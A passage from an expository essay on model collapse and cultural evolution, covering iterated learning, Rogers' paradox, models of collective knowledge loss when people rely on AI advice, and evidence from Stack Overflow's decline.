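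The outcome changes if each nurse adopts the more probable belief. With the same numbers, every nurse believes whatever the anecdote suggests, and in the long run both beliefs are equally likely. A 95% prior that the drug is safe would outweigh any single anecdote, so the second nurse and everyone after would think it safe. Griffiths and Kalish found that the result for such learners depends on how much evidence passes between them and how accurate it is.

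This theory assumes that what people see in the world doesn't affect which language they find plausible. Perfors and Navarro dropped that assumption in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011) and found that the chain should end at a compromise between the prior and the world. They tested this with 36 squares of different sizes and shades. The first person in each chain learned random three-letter words for the squares, and each later person learned the words the previous person typed.

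In some chains the squares fell into two groups by size, small and large, and in others by shade, dark and light. After 20 people, the words mostly followed the grouping in that chain's squares. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, they scored about 0.70 for that grouping and below 0.1 for the other. Perfors and Navarro ran only two chains of each kind, but the results agreed within each pair. A nurse who hears anecdotes but also treats elderly patients is in a similar position, because the patients provide evidence that does not pass through the chain.

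### The need to be understood

A language also has to be useful to the people who speak it. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) uses simulations and laboratory experiments to show that linguistic structure comes from a trade-off between being easy to learn and being useful for communication. One word for everything would be easiest to learn, but speakers couldn't use it to distinguish between meanings. A separate, unrelated word for every meaning would let them do that but would be hard to learn. Under both pressures, languages develop parts that speakers can recombine, as in "small square" and "small circle".

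In September 2024, two months after the OPT-125m experiment, four researchers on iterated learning, including Smith, Kirby and Griffiths, applied these ideas to language models in a one-page letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. Guo, Wu and Yiu cite the letter in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), though they credit it to Shumailov and colleagues. They cite its argument that the trade-off explains why models degrade when they train on their own output. Such training pushes models towards simplicity, but nobody in the loop needs to understand what they produce.

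Guo, Wu and Yiu tested the theory on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, over ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on either all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on three tasks: answering questions from it, checking it for contradictions, and summarising it without losing the meaning.

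They then measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar, as in "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The clinic sent a bill to the patient". For Llama 2, the score began at 0.41, close to the 0.43 of human text. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It ended almost as low with the random filter, at 0.33, but at 0.48 with the task-based filter. Results for Mistral were similar.

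The theory of cultural evolution predicts the early rise, whereas a steady loss of information would produce only a decline. The rise could also have come from the model making messy human text more regular. To rule this out, Guo, Wu and Yiu repeated the experiment with artificial text that was completely regular from the start. The score then rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, so the evidence for a rise is much weaker than the evidence for a fall.

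Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence types kept 32% of its original diversity, and the most common quarter kept 88%. Sentence types that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, and basic grammatical patterns lasted almost nine. Irregular verbs became regular, with "wrung" becoming "wringed" by the third generation, while the far more common "went" mostly survived until the tenth. The task-based filter reduced the loss of irregular forms from 43% to 15%.

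This filter worked better than the one in the earlier story-writing experiment, which kept sentences that sounded acceptable and made the decline steeper. But like the filters for web pages, it would accept a well-written leaflet that doesn't mention the dizziness.

### Losing a skill while everyone tries to learn it

Human groups can lose knowledge even when they value it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled *N* learners who all copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Learners also differ from one another, by an amount β, and a few surpass the person they copied through luck or experiment. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be better, and everyone in the next generation copies that person. The average skill changes in each generation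 by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The skill improves if the number of learners, *N*, is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is below. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich assumed for the results. The threshold is about 620 learners for a skill whose α is seven times β, and about 1,670 for a harder skill whose α is eight times β. When a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, though more slowly, and the harder one begins to decline.

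Henrich used the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools there gradually became rarer and cruder and had disappeared by about 3,000 years ago, while stone tools improved slightly. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

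Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or copied whatever was most common, population size had no effect on skill. People can also practise more to make up for a shortage of gifted learners. Henrich had shown that some learning from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, but his result still requires learners to sometimes copy the best practitioner.

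Henrich's model may therefore be a poor account of Tasmania and still apply to trades where apprentices seek out the best teacher. It also gives a reason to value differences between learners, because β, which measures those differences, multiplies the gain. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that reliance on generative AI makes people's ideas less varied and so slows cultural progress. In Henrich's equation, reducing β by an eighth raises the threshold for the easier skill from 620 learners to 1,670. An AI tutor that made copying more accurate would lower α, which could offset that increase.

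### Rogers' paradox

Copying can also fail when every copy is perfect, because the world changes. Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying can then spread until it no longer benefits anyone. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, the effort of finding it subtracts 0.3, and 5% of answers change every year. People who find answers for themselves are left with 0.7. The first copiers take their answers from people who found them a year ago, so they are right 95% of the time and, with no effort to subtract, average 0.95.

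Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, more people copy from other copiers and more of the answers are out of date. The spread stops when copiers are right only 70% of the time, because they then do no better than people who find out for themselves. About 12% of people still do so at that point. Everyone gets 0.7 on average, the same as if copying were impossible.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a simulation of this kind. Each of 1,000 simulated people could learn alone, with a success rate of about 63% after penalties, or consult the AI without a penalty. The AI learned from the whole population. The population's long-run score for understanding its world was 0.58, the same as without the AI. Making the AI more reliable than human teachers, or giving it a lower penalty, did not raise the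 score.

### One equation for both failures

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, combines the two kinds of failure and applies them to chains of language models. Consider a single item of knowledge, such as a rare word or a person's home city. Fresh data supplies the item to the next model with probability φ. If it doesn't, the next model can get the item only from the previous one. The synthetic data passes it on with probability σ, and it is still true with probability 1 − *u*. The share of items that the models hold correctly settles at

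*q*\* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − *u*)).

Suppose fresh data supplies a tenth of the items in each generation (φ = 0.1) and copying preserves nine tenths (σ = 0.9). If nothing in the world changes, *q*\* is 0.1/0.19, or 0.53. If a tenth of the facts change in every generation (*u* = 0.1), *q*\* falls to 0.1/0.271, or 0.37. The models have an answer for about 53% of the items in both cases, but in the changing world 16% of the items have an outdated answer.

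If copying were perfect and a tenth of the facts changed, *q*\* would again be 0.53. This time the models would have an answer for everything, but 47% of their answers would be outdated. Without fresh data, *q*\* is zero unless copying is perfect and no facts change.

Le first tested a world that does not change, using a simple model that predicts each word mainly from the two before it. One chain began with Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another with Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks. A fixed share was fresh text from the book, and the previous model generated the rest. The table shows how many of the original training text's rare words were left after twelve generations. A word is rare if it is not among the book's 1,000 most common.

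| Fresh text | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, Melville | Rare words in the fresh part alone, Darwin | Rise in perplexity, Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | – | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 15% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 40% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 60% | 1.3 times |

When a tenth of the text in each generation was fresh, about half the rare words survived, although the fresh text contained only 15% of them. Many of the others were in the copied text, left over from fresh text in earlier generations. When Le kept all the earlier text instead of replacing it, every rare word survived.

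Le also calculated how resampling alone would change the word frequencies in these chains. After twelve generations, every result was within one percentage point of the calculation. In this simple model, then, rare words are lost through the same drift that removes single mentions from a list of facts.

After ten generations without fresh text, OPT-125m still had 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% calculated for resampling alone. Each generation began from the model's pretrained parameters, which probably preserved the additional words, much as pretrained parameters seem to have protected the restarted chain in *SIGMA*. Perplexity on human text still more than doubled, from 47 to 102, but with 30% fresh text it levelled off at 56.

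### Keeping the text that looks most normal

Anthropologists call the tendency to copy whatever is most common "conformist copying". It takes little effort and is often sensible, but it removes rare practices faster than copying at random. Le argues that many filters for synthetic data do the same, because they keep the text that most resembles existing text.

To test this, Le used the simple model to produce twice as much text as the next generation needed, then kept half of it. Keeping a random half preserved 20% of Darwin's rare words after twelve generations, the same as with no filter. Keeping the sentences to which a second model, trained on other parts of the book, assigned the highest probability preserved 2%. Keeping the sentences that shared the most phrases with human text preserved 3%, and perplexity rose more than a hundredfold. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56%,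 but it also kept more of the model's mistakes, and perplexity rose twelvefold.

The effect was also large in OPT-125m. When Le kept the half of the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. A developer who removes odd-looking text from a synthetic dataset may therefore do more harm than one who removes nothing. Le did not test filters that compare text with the world, and relies on earlier work with verifiers to claim that they do better.

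### Two thousand changing facts

Old text becomes outdated when the facts it states change, not when new subjects and vocabulary appear. When Le gradually moved the source of fresh text from Darwin to Melville and back, the models missed words that had only just appeared, but what they had copied was no less accurate.

Le therefore invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. In each generation some of them moved, and the fresh text gave their current cities in sentences such as "X lives in Y". The most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each generation's text, and the most obscure about once. Le trained OPT-125m on a mixture of fresh text and the previous model's output for ten generations, then asked each model where everyone lived.

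The table gives the results for 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. An answer is outdated if it names a city where the person used to live.

| People who move each generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Parameters carried over: correct | Parameters carried over: outdated | Fresh text only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
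| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Models that carried their parameters forward did best when nobody moved, because each added new facts to those it already held. They even beat models trained only on fresh text. But they retained old addresses, and their advantage over restarted models shrank from 46 percentage points to 17 as more people moved. Models trained only on fresh text gave outdated answers at most 3% of the time.

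Le measured φ and σ in the world where nobody moved and used them to predict results in the other worlds. For restarted models and less prominent people, the predicted accuracy was off by about two percentage points or less on average. The equation failed for the most prominent people, with some predictions off by as much as 70 points, and it described models with carried-over parameters poorly.

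Carrying parameters forward was a disadvantage in another of Le's tests, which used 20,700 abstracts of computational linguistics papers written after OPT-125m's pretraining. Again, 30% of the text was fresh. Compared with models trained only on fresh text, restarted models gave rare words about 38% lower probability, and models with carried-over parameters about 56% lower. Much of OPT-125m's ability to predict rare words comes from its pretraining, and continued training on its own output seems to weaken that ability.

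### Somebody has to keep finding out

In these experiments Le decided how much fresh text each generation received. In reality people write that text, and they may stop finding things out if they can ask a model instead. Le adds this choice to the theory. People either find out a fact themselves at cost *c* or ask the current model for free, and they move towards whichever option leaves them better off. The next model learns from what they write and from some text that models write directly.

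As in Rogers' paradox, people keep switching to the model until its accuracy falls to 1 − *c*. If finding out costs 0.3, the model ends up right 70% of the time, whatever its design or the amount of its training data. Fresh observations must then make up this share of the training text:

*f*\* = (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *u*)σ) / ((1 − *u*)(1 − (1 − *c*)σ)).

When *c* is 0.3, *f*\* is 12% if 5% of facts change and copying is perfect, 19% if nothing changes but each copy keeps only 90% of the facts, and 29% if both problems occur together. So even in a world that never changes, somebody has to keep learning firsthand, because copying loses facts.

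If models write half of the training text directly, the share of people who must find out for themselves doubles, from 12% to 25% if copying is perfect. The required share also rises if a model always repeats the majority view, because a new fact starts out in the minority. In Le's simulation, it rose from 12% to 32%.

The conclusion that nobody benefits holds only if learning costs everyone the same. When Le let the cost vary between 0 and 0.6, people who found learning easy kept learning and gained nothing from the model, while people who found it hard gained a lot. With models writing 30% of the text, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without a model to 0.84 with one, and the model was right 81% of the time. Le has not tested this with real users, and the calculation assumes that the next model learns from what people write, which would not hold if a developer paid people to make observations.

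### Copying, checking and learning again

Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a solution to Rogers' paradox in 2007. A critical learner copies an answer, checks it against the world, and works out the right one from scratch if the copied answer fails. The checking brings in new information, so the population can do better than it would without copying.

In Le's model, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.21 when finding out costs 0.3. If a check costs 0.05, the population settles into a mixture of people who check and people who ask without checking. The language model is right 93% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.93 instead of 0.70. The mixture is stable because if fewer people check, the language model gets worse and checking becomes more worthwhile. Le concludes that AI tools should make it easy to compare an answer with its source.

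Collins and colleagues found a similar gain in their simulation when people could try the AI's answer first and, if it was wrong, learn on their own. If the AI is right 58% of the time and learning alone works 63% of the time, a person who tries both succeeds about 84% of the time. The gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly. Withholding the AI whenever people would do better alone reduced their reliance on it but did not improve what the population knew.

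Both models assume that people can recognise a wrong answer, and constant use of an AI may weaken that ability. Collins and colleagues tested a related effect instead, in which each use of the AI reduced a person's success at learning alone by a tenth, so that ten uses would leave 35% of the original ability. When people could copy only from the AI, the population ended up knowing less than a population of critical learners whose skills did not fade. When people could also learn from one another, which carried a higher penalty in the model, they gradually used the AI less and the population's knowledge stayed high.

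### Where the comparison breaks down

Language models resemble human learners only loosely. Guo, Wu and Yiu call the correspondence structural because it is still unclear when fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian learning. Their models also saw 50,000 passages per generation, about a thousand times as much data as people see in comparable experiments, and the extra data should slow the drift towards the learner's prior.

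A model is easier to restore than a human skill, because a developer can store the original text and an early model indefinitely and start again from either. A human skill disappears with the last person who has it, unless somebody wrote it down in enough detail for a stranger to learn it.

People, on the other hand, live with the results of what they copy. A builder who copies others by repairing an old brick wall with cement may be called back when the bricks crumble. Pretraining penalizes a model equally whether the advice ruins the wall or saves it. Models that run code or take measurements do get some evidence of their own. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, an AI that learned directly from the world raised the population's understanding if it usually succeeded and used few resources. An AI that often drew the wrong conclusion lowered understanding unless people checked its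 answers.

Human learners also differ from one another, whereas most models of iterated learning give every learner the same assumptions. Smith calls the effect of mixing learners with different assumptions an open question. Nurses, pharmacists and patients notice different things about a drug, so one group may preserve what another forgets. A few large language models trained on much the same web pages are more likely to have the same gaps.

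Rogers' paradox applies in full only to the people who use models, because they weigh the effort of finding something out against the effort of copying it. A model makes no such choice, since its developer sets the amount of fresh text. People's choices may also depend on motives that Le's payoffs leave out, such as curiosity, professional pride or responsibility for an apprentice.

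## What happens to shared knowledge when people ask a model instead of learning

A community can stop adding to its shared knowledge even if each member makes a sensible choice. In Rogers' paradox, this happens because copying an answer takes less effort than finding one. Acemoglu and colleagues give another reason, which is that people learn only for their own benefit, even though their learning usually helps strangers too. If a machine supplies that private benefit, people have less reason to learn, and strangers lose the help they would have received. Peterson argued in 2024, as Le notes, that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether that knowledge could disappear altogether.

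### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In their model, each person estimates two things. One is a general fact that holds across the field, such as how a type of drug affects elderly people. The other is specific to the person's own case, such as how one patient reacts to the drug. An estimate is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge needed to interpret it, and in the simplest version a person succeeds only if both estimates are right.

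The same effort can produce knowledge about a particular case and general knowledge that others can use. A nurse who investigates why a patient is dizzy learns about that patient and also a little about a drug the patient takes. The community combines what she learns about the drug with what others have found. Her contribution to this shared knowledge is too small to affect her results, so she makes the effort only for her patient's sake.

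The AI in the model is agentic, meaning that it tailors recommendations to the user or acts on the user's behalf. It gives advice about the user's particular situation and adds nothing to general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. An estimate with a precision of 1 is right 68% of the time, and one with a precision of 4 is right 95% of the time. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

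1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + λ*Ie*) + Σ²,

where

- *X*(*t*) is the stock of general knowledge in period *t*, measured as the precision of the community's estimate;
- *e* is the effort each person puts into learning;
- *I* is the size of the community that pools its findings;
- λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields;
- Σ² is the variance of the change in the general fact between periods.

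Suppose the stock is 5, the community's effort adds another 5, and Σ² is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, or 1/5, so the stock stays at 5. If everybody stopped learning, the stock would fall to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2, and after ten periods to 0.83. Over those ten periods, the chance of being right about the general fact would drop from 97% to 64%. This happens because new drugs and new diseases appear and the old knowledge fits them less well, even if nobody forgets anything.

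### Why better advice reduces learning

Effort improves an answer less when a person already has a good one. If someone's estimate of the case has a precision of 1, effort that adds one unit of precision raises their chance of being right from 68% to 84%. If advice has already brought the precision to 4, the same effort raises the chance only from 95% to 97%, so most people would make less effort.

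As general knowledge declines, people have even less reason to study their own case, because being right about the case only helps those who are also right about the general fact.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the quantities in their model, so the table below uses illustrative values. People start with a precision of 1 about their own case, each unit of effort adds 1 to it, and an effort of *e* lowers their payoff by *e*²/2. The product λ*I* is 25, and Σ² is again 0.1. Each row shows where the community eventually settles.

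| Precision of the advice | Effort, compared with no advice | Right about the general fact | Right about the case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 1 | 47% | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| 2 | 23% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 6% | 79% | 97% | 77% |
| 6 | 1% | 63% | 99% | 63% |

In the table, moderately accurate advice makes people better off, but very accurate advice (last row) leaves them worse off than no advice at all. No individual could do better by ignoring the very accurate advice, because one person's effort would not restore the general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own cases, long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of advice up to some point and then falls.

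### When knowledge falls to zero

Whether general knowledge can vanish completely depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. In the model, an effort of *e* lowers a person's utility by *e*^α/α, so a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 1/(α − 1) per cent. If the reward halves, effort halves when α is 2 but falls to a sixteenth when α is 1.25.

A very small stock of knowledge recovers if α is above 1.25 and keeps shrinking if α is below it. When the stock is that small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the reward for learning is proportional to its square root. If the stock shrinks to a hundredth of its size, maintaining it takes a ten-thousandth of the effort, and the reward falls to a tenth. With α at 1.5, people's effort falls to a hundredth, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers.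 With α at 1.2, effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking.

So below 1.25, zero knowledge is a stable resting point. A community may also have a second stable resting point with plenty of knowledge, and a tipping point lies between the two. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Beyond a critical accuracy, the upper resting point abruptly disappears, and the community ends up with no general knowledge, however much it started with. A small improvement in accuracy could therefore cause a large loss of knowledge in the long run.

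When α is above 1.25, a community with any knowledge at all recovers some. But its stock of knowledge still falls as advice improves, and approaches zero as the accuracy of the advice grows without limit. The table assumes an α of 2, so the losses it shows occur without any trap.

In the model, pooling knowledge over a larger community always helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. When α is 1.2, making a very large community ten times larger lets it tolerate advice only about 0.9 units more precise before its shared knowledge collapses.

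Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose limiting the accuracy of advice. A regulator would have random noise added to the recommendations to keep them permanently at the precision that is best in the long run. If knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt their knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, says this two-phase policy is generally necessary. But according to the paper itself, a community with enough knowledge can skip the suspension. If a community has too little, even a suspension would fail, because knowledge would keep falling without AI.

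### Does AI add general knowledge?

The assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge is the easiest to dispute. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, published in July 2026, Kallel and El Louadi give the counterexample of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. They add that an assistant can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, or a programmer turn a quick fix into documentation. This would raise λ, the public benefit from each unit of effort, and might make up for people putting in less effort.

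Acemoglu and colleagues examined a version of this objection themselves. They let synthetic data add a fixed amount *s* to the stock in each period:

1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + λ*Ie* + *s*) + Σ².

Knowledge can then no longer fall to zero. With the values used in the table, an *s* of 0.5 is about a tenth of what people contribute when they have no advice. That would keep the stock of knowledge at 2 even if nobody learned anything, and people would be right about the general fact 84% of the time. More accurate advice still lowers the stock for any given *s*, but how much this matters depends heavily on *s*, which nobody has measured.

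Synthetic data counts towards *s* only if it adds information about the world. Acemoglu and colleagues are thinking of games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs, where a program can check the result. A model that rewrites old drug leaflets a thousand times adds nothing to *s*, even if the rewrites are useful as training text.

In another extension, better AI also helps a community pool what its members find. General knowledge still vanishes in the limit unless this benefit grows quickly. When α is 2, each further unit of accuracy would have to enlarge the effective community by about 65% to prevent this.

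### How much effort would people withdraw?

Kallel and El Louadi say the pivotal unknown is the elasticity of effort, or how much less effort people put into learning when a model answers well. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, and many take pride in their work, so they are unlikely to give up learning just because a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic, and give medicine as an example.

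Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that if elasticity is low, the best accuracy lies at or near the highest that technology allows. That does not follow from the original model, in which low elasticity removes the trap but success can still fall as advice improves. In the table, success drops from 83% to 63% even though a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by only 1%, far below the 4% at which a trap becomes possible.

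One proposed way to measure the response is to compare teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count public contributions, such as documentation and shared solutions, and distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether. This would measure only the short-run response. Norms and training rules could change it in either direction over a longer period.

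Past fears about new technology give some reason for calm. Kallel and El Louadi recall Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory, and the similar fears that printing and the internet caused. But they concede that the comparison is limited, because earlier tools mostly stored and transmitted the results of reasoning, whereas agentic AI can replace the reasoning.

### Could anyone limit accuracy?

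A company that deliberately made its product worse would lose customers to its competitors, and a government that required this would fear falling behind other countries. Accuracy also has many aspects, so a regulator would struggle to define a limit on it, let alone check that other countries complied with it. Kallel and El Louadi consider rules for single professions and mandatory warnings more realistic, since several professions already restrict how their members may give advice.

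A limit would be even harder to defend because its harm would come before its benefit. If a regulator reduced the precision of advice from 6 to 2 in the community in the table, success would fall from 63% to 58% in the first period, because people would have worse advice before general knowledge had recovered. Success would eventually rise to 83%. Users would see the loss at once but might never connect the later gain with the rule.

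Better pooling of human knowledge avoids this conflict. In the model, it raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy, and it does not require anyone to withhold a good answer. For the same reason, Kallel and El Louadi favour it as a more practical remedy than a cap.

### When AI trains on beliefs it has shaped

In the formal model of knowledge collapse, the AI is not retrained, and its advice about individual cases stays equally accurate even as general knowledge vanishes. The advice becomes useless only because people can no longer interpret it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) connects knowledge collapse with model collapse. People in its model can make an effort, rely on AI or do no work, and the AI gets worse as its own output enters its training data. The amount of harm depends on how severe the model collapse is and how strong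 a reason people have to do the task without AI.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a different loop, in which an AI learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. Everyone starts with one independent, imperfect observation of the same fact, and no further observations follow. In each round, people average the beliefs of their contacts with the AI's latest answer. The AI updates its answer too:

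new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs.

A high ρ means people update slowly. They eventually agree, and the best estimate they could agree on is the plain average of all the original observations.

Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority and one third to a minority, and everyone is five times as likely to be in contact with a member of their own group as with an outsider. The majority's observations should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. Without AI they have 76%, because members of the larger group mostly hear one another. Now suppose an AI trains on both groups in proportion to their size, and the majority gives the AI's answers a weight of 10% while the minority gives them 90%.

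| AI | Majority's influence on the final belief |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 78% |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | 71% |
| Ideal result | 67% |

The fast AI makes matters worse even though its training data represent both groups fairly. It soon learns from minority members who are repeating its own earlier answers, while the majority's views are still mostly their own. The slow AI keeps more of its first answer, which it formed from the original observations. Keeping the original human text in a training set protects a chain of language models in much the same way.

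Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove a more general result for strongly segregated groups. They assume that the AI's designer doesn't know exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of training weights improves on having no AI whatever the segregation and reliance turn out to be, but if it updates too fast, almost no weights do. Giving the minority extra weight helps when segregation is moderate but does harm when it is low or very high.

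Slow updating has no downside in this model because the fact never changes and nobody makes a new observation. If the manufacturer changed the drug's formula, an AI that updates slowly would keep describing the old one. So the result supports protecting independent observations more strongly than it supports retraining less often.

Local models also do better than a single global one. Suppose hospital staff have first-hand knowledge of a drug and builders have first-hand knowledge of brick walls. A local AI for each subject trains only on the group that knows it, and each group relies on its own AI more than the other group does. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that these local models improve learning about both subjects compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with a global model makes learning worse for at least one subject. The set-up favours this outcome because people with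 no information about a subject start with a belief of zero, and the global AI trains on those beliefs as if they were evidence. A global model that could recognise who had first-hand knowledge might avoid the problem.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors in such a loop die out. In their model, repetition multiplies errors by *a* each round, AI supplies a share μ of what people read, and checking removes a share δ of the errors. Without any filtering of the AI's output, their equations imply that errors die out if

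(1 − δ) × (μ + (1 − μ)*a*) < 1.

If *a* is 1.2 and half of what people read comes from AI, removing 5% of errors through checking is not enough, because the left-hand side is 1.045, still above 1. Removing 10% lowers it to 0.99. In these equations, the share of old data used in retraining affects how fast errors change, but not whether they grow or shrink. Unlike in the model with two groups, slow updating alone would not save this system.

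### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers provide the clearest evidence that people ask AI instead of one another. Stack Overflow received 207,169 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month. It received 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports these counts from the site's public database. The share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

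AI cannot explain the first part of the decline, which happened before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame the site for closing questions quickly and being harsh towards beginners. But if the number of questions had kept falling at its average rate from 2014 to 2022, the site would still have received roughly 80,000 questions in September 2026.

The 25% decline that Kallel and El Louadi cite covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated it by comparing Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) object in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that such a comparison also includes the effects of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow.

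Their own study found no such decline on Reddit, a collection of discussion forums. They compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects like law, personal finance and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same six months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. There did not seem to be enough AI-written posts to hide a decline.

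Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust small estimates, including some for Stack Overflow, but ordinary differences of that size could not explain a 99% fall in under four years. Their main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI.

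Acemoglu and colleagues cite similar evidence from Wikipedia, where Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects on contributions in that study as bounded. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote the study with Lyu, so it is not independent support for their theory.

### Fewer posts or less knowledge?

A fall in the number of questions need not mean an equal loss of knowledge. Thousands of beginners used to ask questions the site had already answered. These duplicates added almost nothing, so the public loses little if they go to a chatbot instead.

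Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which questions disappeared. They used an AI system to grade 54,600 questions, most or all about Python programming, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined most on subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered well, where language models had plenty of text to learn from. Earlier studies described in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) likewise found that newer users left first and that the remaining questions were more complex and better documented.

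Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. Easy questions disappeared faster than advanced ones. But if the same shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions would still have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, a loss of 86%.

The answers to those hard questions may still exist somewhere else. Programmers who find a solution with an AI assistant may record it in a company's internal pages or a project's documentation, or they may not record it at all. Kallel and El Louadi stress that data from a single platform cannot show whether knowledge has moved elsewhere or was never produced. A senior executive at Stack Overflow, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), similarly said that people who predict the site's demise are confusing a change in how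 people access knowledge with its disappearance. The company has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is sound.

Knowledge is less useful to others once it moves into private chats. A public answer had a date, and other users could add that it no longer worked in a newer version. KIberblick points out that an agent's answer has neither a date nor corrections from other users, and that five colleagues may now ask the same question separately and get five slightly different answers. An AI company might learn from those conversations if it trains on them, but other developers and the public could not.

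The important measure for the theory is how many new and tested findings become available to people who did not make them. Forum traffic is a poor measure of this. If nurses stopped posting routine questions about doses, a forum could lose most of its traffic but hardly any knowledge, while losing its one report of dizziness might not visibly change traffic.

### Skills after using AI

Knowledge also depends on people who can produce and check it, so a loss of skill could do harm even if all existing writing survived. Experiments that measure how people perform with AI can't by themselves detect this loss, because people's results can improve while their own ability declines. Customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved problems faster, with the largest gains among the less experienced, and professionals given a writing tool finished sooner and wrote better. Kallel and El Louadi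 cite both results as evidence that AI can free effort for other work, but both studies measured performance with the tool.

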